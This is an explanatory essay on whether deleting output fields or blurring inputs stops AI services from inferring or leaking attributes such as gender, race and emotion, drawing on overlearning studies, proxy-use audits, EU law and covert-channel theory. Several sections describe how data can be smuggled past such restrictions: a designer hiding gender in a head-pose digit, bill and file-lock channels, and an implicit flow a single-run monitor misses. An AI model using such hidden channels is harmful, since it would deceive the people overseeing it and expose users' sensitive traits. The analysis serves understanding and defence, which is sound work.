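# Can Interface Restrictions Keep an AI System from Inferring or Leaking Forbidden Attributes?

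## Interface restrictions and the attributes they target

An interface restriction is a limit on what a software service accepts or returns. Companies use these restrictions to stop AI systems from reporting forbidden attributes, which are facts about a person, such as race, gender, health or emotion, that a law or company policy puts off limits. For example, on 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire seven outputs of its Azure Face API: emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another and getting answers back. Customers send the Face API a photograph and receive a list of measurements for each face in it. Before the change, that list could include a gender field set to "male" or "female" and emotion scores between 0 and 1, according to Microsoft's *FaceAttributes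 interface*.

Microsoft doubted the science of emotion recognition. It wrote that experts do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between facial expression and emotional state does not hold across regions, populations and uses. It also feared misuse of sensitive attributes in general, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. If emotion scores are unsound, deleting the field solves most of the problem, because customers no longer receive them. But deleting a gender field keeps customers from sorting people by gender only to the extent that they cannot get the gender some other way.

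New customers lost access to the seven fields on the day of the announcement, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Customers could still get the box around each face, facial landmarks such as the pupils and the tip of the nose, the angle of the head, glasses, occlusion, and measures of image quality without applying. At the same time, Microsoft began requiring approval for face recognition, which matches a face to a known person. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022), a notice to customers the following month, applies that requirement only to the "Identify" and "Verify" features of the Face API.

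Microsoft kept the ability to estimate the seven attributes for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that, according to Fortune (2022), describes objects for people with visual impairments. The change affected who could read the estimates. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* urged readers at the time to look carefully at the wording, since Microsoft had referred only to open-ended access through the API.

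### What the service returns today

The Face API now offers a face box, 27 landmark points and nine attributes. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists the attributes as accessories, blur, exposure, glasses, head pose, mask, noise, occlusion and suitability for recognition. None of the seven withdrawn attributes is on that list.

Microsoft's documents differ on how firmly it has withdrawn the seven capabilities. An earlier version of its developers' guide, *Call the Detect API*, listed all seven as retired. The current version lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are now "limited", and a customer with "a responsible use case" may email the Face team to ask for them. Yet Microsoft's Transparency Note, a guide to the proper use of the service, still describes all seven as retired for general use and reserved for selected accessibility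 tools. The technical reference, Microsoft's *Face Detection Operations*, fits the current developers' guide better. It still lists age, smile, facial hair and hair as attributes that a program can request, but no longer lists emotion, gender or makeup. At least four of the seven therefore remain in the interface, and access to them depends on Microsoft's permission.

The remaining fields matter because a customer could still try to compute a smile score from the landmarks after the "smile" field is deleted, though the estimate might be poor. Several of the 27 points lie on parts of the face that move in a smile. In the sample answer in Microsoft's technical reference, the corners of the mouth are 33.9 pixels apart, the pupils 34.4, and the inner edges of the lips 3.3. The developers' guide includes code that uses the lip coordinates to find the centre of the mouth and the direction of the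 face.

### Where a restriction can sit

Information about a person passes through a chain of five links:

person → input → model → interface → recipient

The input is the photograph, recording or text that reaches the system. The model is the learned part that turns the input into scores, labels or sentences. The interface is the surrounding code that controls which requests come in and which results go out. Whatever it still returns after a restriction is the permitted output. The recipient is whoever observes that output and may try to recover the attribute from it. In 2022, Microsoft acted at the interface by deleting fields from the results. A company can also act on the input, the model or the recipient, and Microsoft has acted on two of these.

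Microsoft's Azure cloud blurs every face it detects in customers' images before passing them to certain OpenAI models. Microsoft announced the measure for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision as a way to prevent identification by face, but blurring also hides expressions. De Angeli (2025), in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, reported asking two later models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, what expression a face was making. Through Azure, the models commented on posture and other details instead, and when asked directly they answered that the face was blurry. Through OpenAI's own API, the same models described the expression. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that the blurring happens before the model runs and that customers cannot switch it off. This is one user's trial, but because it compares the same models with and without blurring, it shows unusually clearly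 that they failed on Azure because they couldn't see the face, not because they couldn't read expressions. The blurring does not hide posture, clothing or background, so the models still received that information.

Microsoft relies on a contract to restrict what recipients infer. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services, it forbids customers to infer a person's gender, race, nationality, religion or specific age, and separately forbids them to infer emotional states from faces or speech. It exempts age range, hair colour and the position of the mouth, "e.g., smile or frown". A customer therefore appears to be allowed under that clause to compute a smile from the landmarks, but not to go on to label the person happy. The contract's restrictions differ from those Microsoft imposed by deleting fields. A contract also works only to the extent that customers comply or Microsoft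 detects violations.

A developer can also train the model not to reveal an attribute, such as by teaching it to refuse a question or to erase the attribute from its internal representation. This training-based restriction is part of the model's learned weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interface restrictions, such as blurring an image or deleting a field, are instead one kind of structural restriction, a limit that code or architecture enforces from outside the weights.

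Voice assistants offer an example of each. In the older design, which He, Qi and colleagues (2025) call a cascaded pipeline in *The Model Hears You*, a separate speech-recognition program transcribes the recording and passes only the text to the language model. Pitch, accent and tone of voice never reach the language model, however it was trained. The speaker's choice of words does, and it may reveal a lot about them. The drawback is that emphasis, laughter and the presence of a second speaker are also lost. He, Qi and colleagues nonetheless recommend that developers ask whether an application needs more than the transcript. They appeal to the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the access its job requires.

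GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, instead processes audio directly in a single network. OpenAI trained it to refuse when a user asks it to infer the speaker's race, gender identity, religious beliefs or intelligence from the voice, and to give a hedged answer about traits that a voice can plausibly show, such as an accent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of both behaviours, in which an early version of the model responded correctly in 60% of cases and the released version in 84%. The remaining 16% is not a leak rate, because it includes both answers that the model should have withheld and refusals or unhedged answers where it should have given a hedged one. A restriction that relies on training makes correct responses more likely but does not guarantee them. The voice also stays available inside the network whether or not the model refuses, so the model may infer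 an attribute that it never reveals.

### Four recipients

How much a restriction protects depends on who receives the output. An ordinary customer asks for head angle and image quality, reads them as the documentation describes, and does nothing further with them. Once the gender field is removed, such a customer would not recognise any gender information in the output.

A customer with other AI tools can train a second model to predict the attribute from the permitted output, for instance from the 27 landmarks. If the customer still has the original photograph, it is easier to send it to a different company, and Microsoft's deletion of a field does not prevent this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a service called Rekognition that returns facial attributes on request, including gender, emotions, age range, smile and beard.

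The third recipient colludes with the model's designer, and the two have agreed on a code in advance. For example, the last digit of a head-pose angle could be even for men and odd for women. This changes the angle so little that the output looks normal to an ordinary customer, but the recipient can read the attribute from the digit. Such an arrangement is a covert channel, a path that carries information although it was not meant to carry any.

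Encryption prevents a network eavesdropper from reading the messages between customer and service, including the output, but the eavesdropper can still record how long the messages are and how quickly the answer comes back. Microsoft notes in its technical reference that analysing face attributes takes extra computing time. The delay can therefore depend on what the customer requested, whether or not it also depends on the face.

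### Measuring what a recipient learns

To compare these recipients one needs a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a quantity before learning it. For an attribute A whose values a have probabilities p(a), it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

An attribute that splits a population evenly in two has an entropy of 1 bit. If the split is 90 to 10 the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess is usually right anyway. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy once the recipient has seen the output Y:

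I(A;Y) = H(A) − H(A|Y),

where H(A|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible outputs. It is zero exactly when the output and the attribute are statistically independent.

He and colleagues ran an experiment with GPT-4o that makes a convenient example. They had 43 synthetic voices, 20 male and 23 female, speak the same sentence: "I consider myself a great construction worker." They told the model to decide whether the speaker should be promoted and to return one of two fixed answers, promoted or not, and nothing else. There was no gender field, and hardly any output. The model recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones, which is 13 and 8 voices. Dividing each count by 43 gives the joint probabilities, the chance that a voice drawn at random falls into a given cell:

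| | Promoted | Not promoted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male voice | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.465 |
| Female voice | 0.186 | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| Total | 0.488 | 0.512 | 1 |

Before seeing the verdict, a recipient knows only that a voice has a 0.465 probability of being male, which gives an entropy of 0.9965 bits. If the verdict is "promoted", 13 of the 21 voices are male and the entropy is 0.9587 bits. If it is "not promoted", 7 of the 22 are male and the entropy is 0.9024 bits. Weighting these two entropies by how often each verdict occurs gives 0.4884 × 0.9587 + 0.5116 × 0.9024 = 0.9299 bits. The mutual information is the reduction in entropy, 0.9965 − 0.9299 = 0.0666 bits.

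Even a fifteenth of a bit is enough to improve a recipient's guesses. A recipient who knew only the totals would guess "female" every time and be right for 23 of the 43 voices, or 53%. One who guessed "male" after each promotion and "female" after each rejection would be right for 28, or 65%.

The figure is a rough estimate. In a sample of 43, chance alone would produce about 0.017 bits on average even if the voice made no difference, and He and colleagues found smaller gaps or none when they varied the set-up. If the speech-recognition program transcribed every recording alike, a cascaded pipeline would reduce the figure to exactly zero here, because the language model would receive 43 identical texts.

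Mutual information has two limitations that matter for the recipients above. First, it is an average, so it can be low even when an output leaks a great deal about a few people. If an output discloses an evenly split attribute with certainty for one randomly chosen person in a thousand and reveals nothing about the rest, the mutual information is 0.001 bits. Second, it ignores the effort needed to infer the attribute. The Face API computes its answer from the photograph, so even the old gender field added zero bits for a customer who held the photograph and could analyse it perfectly. The field still saved that customer the work of analysing the photographs, however many they sent. The same field would have given new information to a recipient who never saw the photograph, such as an employer who gets only a score from an outside firm.

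Let A be the forbidden attribute, O everything that a given recipient observes, and K what that recipient already has, such as a photograph, a population statistic or a secret code. O is the permitted output for the first three recipients, and message lengths and timing for the eavesdropper. I(A;O|K) is the information that O adds about A for someone who already has K. The question is how large this quantity is after the field is removed, and how much of that information the recipient can extract with the tools available.

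## Inferring, revealing and acting on an attribute

A rule that puts an attribute off limits can forbid a system from inferring it, revealing it or acting on it. A system infers an attribute when it works it out from other data. It reveals the attribute when a recipient can learn something new about it from the output, which I(A;O|K) measures. It acts on the attribute when the attribute changes a decision. A company can break any one of these prohibitions without breaking the other two.

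In 2012 the American retailer Target drew criticism for predicting from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and then marketing baby items to them. Target both inferred an attribute and acted on it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) works through several variations on this case, which help distinguish the prohibitions from one another.

A shop's software can reveal a pregnancy without inferring it. Suppose the software only adds up the price of each customer's purchases and prints a list of them. Anyone who sees prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion on the list can guess that the customer is pregnant.

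A shop can also act on a pregnancy that it neither infers nor reveals. Suppose it runs a pharmacy and already has its customers' pregnancies on file. It sends baby adverts to pregnant customers who read adverts and to non-pregnant customers who don't. If half of the pregnant customers and half of the others read adverts, half of each group receives the baby adverts. The mailing list alone then gives no information about who is pregnant, even though the shop used pregnancy to compile it. But anyone who has the list and also knows which customers read adverts can work out exactly who is pregnant, so the shop complies with the ban on revealing pregnancy only towards people who lack that knowledge.

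A model can infer an attribute internally without revealing it or acting on it. A network that labels faces "male" or "female" may form an estimate of race in an intermediate step. If its last step does not use that estimate, and gender and race are unrelated among the people it labels, the label neither reveals race nor depends on it.

Inferring is the hardest of the three to define, because a photograph already contains all the information about race that a network could extract from it, and the network can only make that information easier to use. Researchers therefore test for inference with a probe, a small second model that they train to predict the attribute from the first model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contained the information in a form that a simple model could use. A more powerful probe might still succeed where a simple one fails.

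### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, used this kind of test to show that networks learn attributes unrelated to their task. They trained small networks on seven tasks and tried to recover a second attribute from the last internal layer before the output. In the two gender classifiers, this layer holds just 64 numbers.

The attacker sees the network's internal numbers for a new person but not the photograph or text behind them. This can happen when a phone runs the early layers of a network and sends the result to a server that runs the rest, a design some engineers had proposed to protect privacy. The attacker can also run the early layers on other examples, and has a labelled set half as large as the original training data.

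The table shows the attacker's accuracy in per cent. "Guess" is the accuracy from always naming the most common answer. The two right-hand columns are for networks that Song and Shmatikov censored using methods explained below.

| Data | Network's task | Attribute recovered | Guess | Uncensored | Adversarial censoring | Information censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Mortality index above zero | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
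| UTKFace photos | Gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| FaceScrub photos | Gender | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Places365 photos | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
| PIPA photos | Identity | Two heads from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

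On FaceScrub, the attacker picked the right person out of 500 a third of the time, using 64 numbers that the network had computed only to tell men from women. The improvement over guessing was smaller for race, at 62% against 42.5%. Gender alone cannot explain either result, because it was almost unrelated to race or identity in these datasets, with associations of 0.035 and 0.044 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

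Some of the other rows are weaker evidence. Age is somewhat related to mortality in the health records (0.149). The networks for Places365 and PIPA started from layers already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large general image collection, so some of what the attacker recovered may come from that earlier training.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. The attacker recovered race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as before. A developer therefore cannot prevent this by keeping racial variety out of the training data. But it is unclear how much training contributed, because even an untrained network passes on some information about the picture, and comparing the attacker's accuracy with guessing does not separate this from what the network learned.

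A further experiment partly answers that doubt. Song and Shmatikov retrained the networks to predict the sensitive attribute, using only 2% to 10% as much data as before. The retrained networks beat networks trained from scratch by 7 to 15 percentage points on FaceScrub and by 7 to 13 on the tweets. Training for the permitted task had evidently given them features that were also useful for the forbidden one. On the health records, the retrained networks had no consistent advantage.

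### Why networks learn more than their task

A network's early layers learn general features of the data that serve many tasks. Song and Shmatikov compared gender classifiers with networks trained to predict race or identity. The early layers of both were very similar from very early in training, and on FaceScrub even the late layers were similar. Ordinary training does not push a network to discard such features, because it rewards correct answers and does not penalise surplus information.

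Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied data makes the effect stronger. They trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on photographs of 500, using the same number of photographs for each. The classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point. This suggests that it had to learn richer features to give the same two answers, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

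### Censoring the representation

Song and Shmatikov tried two ways to remove the attribute from the internal layer. In adversarial censoring, a second network tries to guess the attribute from the layer during training. The main network earns credit for doing its own task well and for making the second network fail. Information censoring instead adds penalties to the training goal. Writing x for the input, y for the task's answer, s for the sensitive attribute and z for the internal layer, the network tries to maximise

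I(z;y) − β I(z;x) − λ I(z;s).

The first term rewards keeping information the task needs, the second penalises keeping any information about the input, and the third penalises keeping information about the attribute. β and λ set the size of the penalties. Since nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, training uses an approximation.

Adversarial censoring lowered the attacker's accuracy on every task, but by less than five points on the health records, FaceScrub and the tweets. It also made the models worse at their intended tasks. Accuracy fell from 76% to 58% at predicting a tweeter's age, and from 77% to 52% at identifying people in PIPA. Stronger censoring did not help, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attribute easier to recover.

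An attacker can also undo part of the censoring. Song and Shmatikov trained a converter that turns censored numbers into an imitation of uncensored ones. The converter raised recovery of race from 53.3% to 59.4%, and recovery of identity from 30.2% to 40.4%, higher than without any censoring. Earlier researchers reported better results for the same kind of censoring, but they tested it with a weaker probe than the opponent the network had trained against. A failed attempt to recover an attribute therefore doesn't show that the attribute is gone from the network, because a stronger probe might still recover it.

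Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes, though their results are a little more favourable to it than that. On Places365, information censoring cut recovery from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the permitted task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. The converter raised recovery only to 3.1%. When they applied mild adversarial censoring to the first layer of the FaceScrub network, the gender classifier lost 1.7 points, and retraining it to recognise identities gave at most half a point of advantage over training from scratch. At a higher setting, the same censoring lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by 45 points, almost to guessing. Censoring therefore works sometimes, but a developer cannot count on it. These methods also all need a list of attributes to censor and examples of each.

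### Chatbots' impressions of their users

Chatbots infer things about the people they talk to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this on three open-weight language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2), using 14,000 artificial conversations built from templates. In each, a simulated user introduces themselves and then asks for six pieces of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching movies, and stereotypes of one group in others, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

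To read a model's impression of a user, the team added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and applied a probe to the model's internal numbers at that point. They had trained the probe only on introductions, in which users either stated their group outright or gave no information, so its training data contained no stereotypes. When the probe classified a user as Asian after a conversation about miso soup, the model's internal state therefore resembled its state after a user says they are Asian.

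With Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations containing Asian stereotypes and 7.4% of neutral ones. With Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases, across all models and groups.

Indirect questions revealed some of the impressions. After a conversation full of Asian stereotypes, Llama was asked for a story about the user attending a festival of their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Suppressing the direct answer, much like suppressing a gender field in an API, doesn't change the model's impression or the other outputs that the impression shapes.

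Users could not always correct a model's impression of them by stating their identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave some simulated users an explicit introduction, followed by stereotypes of a different group. In Gemma's conversations with non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe found the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group only 24% to 39%. Llama followed the introduction more closely, but its internal state still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

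The added sentence weakens the probe results because it prompts the model to consider gender or race, and the model may not make the same inference in an ordinary chat. The indirect answers do not have this problem, though they showed an effect only for some models and groups. Real users also rarely include six stereotypes of one group in a conversation.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for a similar effect with political views in ChatGPT. They invented two users with opinions on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. One user's opinions were typical of Republican voters in the United States and the other's were typical of Democrats, but neither user named a party. ChatGPT received the opinions either as custom instructions, which a user types into the settings, or through its memory feature, which saves details from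 past chats. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory after ten repetitions of the bare statements, and the researchers had to argue the points with it before it stored them.

The researchers then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican user's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic user's "democracy" and "global". Both methods had similar effects. An opinion that a user voices in one chat can therefore affect answers in another. The experiment does not show the model's internal state, so ChatGPT may have inferred a party or simply matched its tone to the four stored opinions. Because there were only eight questions and answers vary between runs, the experiment suggests that outputs reveal a user's political leanings but is weak evidence that the model infers them.

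### Acting through a stand-in

A company that is forbidden to use an attribute can still use a proxy that predicts it. Under the principle Datta and colleagues call "use privacy", a system should "simulate ignorance" of a protected attribute by keeping both the attribute and its proxies out of its decisions. They do not demand real ignorance, because a company with detailed records can often infer the attribute anyway. A system may even infer that someone is pregnant, provided the inference does not affect its decisions.

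They call the use of a stand-in "proxy use" and define it by looking at the steps inside a program. A program has proxy use of an attribute if the result of some step is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the final decision. Writing X for the result of the step and Z for the attribute, they measure association as

d(X,Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z),

where H(X,Z) is the entropy of the pair. The value is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They measure influence as the probability that the decision changes when the step's result for one person is replaced by the result for another person picked at random. An auditor chooses a threshold for each.

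Suppose that the shop with the disguised mailing list now detects pregnancy perfectly from purchases, and that half its customers are pregnant. The step that checks purchases has an association of 1 with pregnancy. Swapping in another customer's result changes the value half the time, and each change flips the decision to send an advert, so the influence is 0.5. The adverts themselves have no association with pregnancy, so an auditor who compared only pregnant and non-pregnant customers' chances of receiving one would find nothing wrong.

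A proxy and the attribute must each predict the other. A complete shopping history may predict pregnancy, but pregnancy does not predict a complete shopping history, so the history as a whole is not a proxy. Without this condition, almost every model with rich inputs would break the rule. If only the last digit of a postcode predicts race, a program that reads the postcode has proxy use only if it uses that digit.

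Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. Such a definition would have to:

- count any direct use of the attribute
- treat a program the same way if it predicts the attribute from other inputs instead of receiving it
- disregard inputs that have no effect
- clear any program whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute.

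A proxy's effect can cancel out when a program's steps are merged into a single function, so whether the program has proxy use under this definition depends on how it is written. An auditor who can only send requests through an API may therefore be unable to tell whether a system has proxy use.

Their detection method searches every step of a decision tree, a linear model or a random forest for proxies, and a person then judges whether each one is acceptable. For example, income may be a fair basis for a loan even when it is associated with health. The method requires the company's cooperation, and it is much harder to apply to a neural network, whose individual steps may not correspond to concepts. Taken together, the 64 numbers in the gender classifier are not a proxy for race, because race does not determine them, but some combination of them might be.

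Overlearning, in these terms, establishes association but not influence. For chatbots, there is also some evidence of influence. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards the group that the user had stated, the model mentioned that group more often in its answers. The same technique failed when they pushed the state towards "no information", as answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

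### What the law forbids

Two prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act explicitly cover inference. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer the emotions of people at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. This list is fixed and does not include gender, age or health. Both prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

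The wording suggests a ban on inferring. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban is narrower and often depends on purpose and use. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

The Commission reads the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. The ban therefore applies to software that infers an employee's mood from typing rhythm, but not from the written words. Observing that someone is smiling is allowed, but concluding that the person is happy is emotion recognition. A call centre may not track its employees' anger, but it may use emotion recognition to train them if the results never reach the personnel department and cannot affect promotion. The system makes the same inference in both cases, but different people receive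 the result and use it for different purposes.

It is not always clear whether the ban covers unintended inference. A system that watches a stadium crowd for aggression will also pick up the emotions of security staff. The Commission places such systems outside the ban because staff are not their target, but employers must still make sure that staff are not harmed as a result. However, a footnote extends the ban to products merely "capable of inferring emotions" when a company puts them on the market. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that infers emotions as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also detect mood.

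The Commission says the ban covers only systems whose objective is to infer race or another listed trait. It would probably not cover a gender classifier that overlearns race. It would probably not cover a chatbot that guesses a user's politics from typed opinions either, because those are not biometric data.

Both prohibitions remain unchanged in the current text of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, these bans are set to take effect on 2 December 2026. They cover even a system with another purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators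 did not write a similar test for emotion or race, although one would have brought unintended inference much more clearly within the law.

Data protection law goes further in some respects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of personal data that reveal race, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and of data about health and sex life. Processing includes almost anything a company does with data, so a company can break the rule by inferring such a fact about an identifiable person, even if it never discloses it. This rule comes closest to a general ban on inference, though it has many exceptions. Song and Shmatikov doubt that regulators could enforce such a ban against learned models, since nobody can list everything a network has learned to recognise. They advise regulators to focus on how companies apply models. That is sensible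 for attributes that are only encoded in a hidden layer, but it does not excuse a company that extracts them.

Discrimination law mainly concerns acting on an attribute. In the EU, an employer may not treat someone worse because of sex or race or, without good justification, apply a neutral-looking criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A gap in promotion verdicts between male and female voices could break these rules even if the model never estimated the speaker's gender.

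Checking for discrimination usually requires knowing the attribute, so a ban on inferring an attribute can make a ban on acting on it harder to enforce. The EU addresses this with exceptions. The European Commission notes that companies may label biometric datasets by group to make sure every group is fairly represented. The July 2026 amendment also lets more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

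### What deleting a field achieves

Deleting an output field only stops the system from revealing an attribute through that field. The model still computes its internal layers as before, so the deletion does not limit inference unless the company also removes the component that estimates the attribute. Microsoft kept that component for its accessibility tools.

Deleting the gender field from a service's output stops customers from basing decisions on it, which may prevent a good deal of casual discrimination. But a service that makes the decision itself, such as one that returns only "promote" or "do not promote", can still treat men and women differently. To show that it complies with a ban on acting on gender, a company has to examine the service's decisions and the steps behind them, and for a ban on inferring gender it has to look inside the model.

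## What it means for an output to leak nothing

A service obeys a ban on revealing an attribute only if the outputs it still returns leak nothing about that attribute. Computer security researchers began trying to define this condition in the 1970s, when they worried about programs borrowed from strangers.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program (the "service"), such as a tax calculator, on private data. The service needs the data to do its work but must not pass them to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A customer who gets wrong results can use them as evidence in a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

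In Lampson's simpler examples, the service can store the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or send a message to the owner's program. Other leaks are harder to spot.

The service can hide data in its bill, because the service's owner has to get a copy. For example, it might charge $10.01 for one value and $10.02 for another. Restricting the form of the bill reduces what it can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits", Lampson wrote, but reducing it to zero is much harder. A gender recorded as one of two values needs only one bit, so even the restricted bill can carry it.

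A service can also leak data through file locks. Some operating systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read can therefore signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by leaving it closed, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. In Lampson's scheme, one file carries the bit, a second signals that the bit is ready, and a third signals that the owner's program has read it. Repeating the cycle sends any number of bits.

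The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, for instance by changing its paging rate, which is how often it moves data between memory and disk. Another program on the same machine can detect the resulting change in its own speed. This signal is noisy, but with a suitable encoding the message gets through, perhaps very slowly, however small the effect is.

Lampson sorted these routes into three classes. Storage channels are files, locks and anything else the service can alter and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are effects nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine.

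The bill in Lampson's example is the closest parallel to an AI service with a deleted field because it is a permitted output. The owner needs it, and a bill with a hidden message looks like any other. A head-pose angle can leak gender in the same way if its last digit encodes it. Only the recipient differs, since Lampson's customer hides data from the service's owner, while a face-analysis company hides gender from its customers.

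Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough, but this is impractical because the ban would have to cover even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. Lampson therefore allowed calls to trusted programs and required that any untrusted program it calls be confined too. The trusted operating system has to block the storage channels. Under a rule Lampson called masking, the customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate channels, such as the bill, and the covert channels. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the bill in advance, and the service accepts or refuses the job before seeing the data, since a refusal could otherwise reveal something about the data. The operating system then holds the program to what the customer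 specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding fake disk accesses. Since this can be inefficient, Lampson also suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels and accepting some leakage.

Later work confirmed that covert channels are the hardest to close. According to Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing them may be impossible where programs share physical resources. The US government's "Orange Book" for evaluating secure systems treated a leak of 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals ran at that speed. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, objected that even one bit per second would soon expose a 512-bit encryption key, since the whole key would leak in under nine minutes.

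Millen reports that researchers came to classify storage and timing channels as covert, and to call the misuse of legitimate channels "information hiding". They did not apply this distinction consistently, since they also described data smuggled in network headers as a covert channel. The code in the head-pose angle is also a covert channel under that looser usage.

### Noninterference

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined security by what a recipient sees, instead of listing channels. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

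They modelled a system as a machine that receives a sequence of commands w, each from some user. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the whole sequence, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. G does not interfere with group G′ if

out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. For example, if G can create, edit and delete a file without interfering with u, and the file did not exist at the start, then u will always see that it does not exist.

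For a single program the definition is simpler. Let a be the secret input, x the public input and f(a, x) everything the recipient observes. The program satisfies noninterference if

f(a, x) = f(a′, x)

for all a, a′ and x. In words, changing the secret never changes what the recipient observes. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, stress that any such guarantee depends on what f includes. If the recipient has a stopwatch, the running time belongs in it.

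Noninterference limits revealing and not inferring. A program may use the secret in any calculation it likes, provided the visible result stays the same.

### A deleted field that still leaks

Consider a program that works with a variable called gender, which holds 0 or 1:

```
1  answer.gender = gender
2  answer.code = gender
3  answer.queue = 1
4  if gender == 0: answer.queue = 0
5  delete answer.gender
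6  return answer
```

Line 5 is the interface restriction. The customer receives only the code and the queue number:

| Secret gender | Code returned | Queue returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the secret changes both outputs, so the program fails noninterference twice. Line 2 copies the secret under another name. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) calls this an explicit flow. Lines 3 and 4, which follow an example in that paper, leak the secret without copying it. They write the constants 1 and 0, and the secret determines only whether line 4 takes effect. This is an implicit flow. A programmer who removed line 2 and searched for other places that store gender in the answer would miss this flow and find only line 1, which stores gender in a field that line 5 deletes.

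When gender is 1, the assignment in line 4 does not run, yet a queue number of 1 reveals the gender. A monitor that checked only this run would find nothing suspicious, because the program just writes a constant to the queue field. Detecting the leak requires comparing this run with the one where gender is 0.

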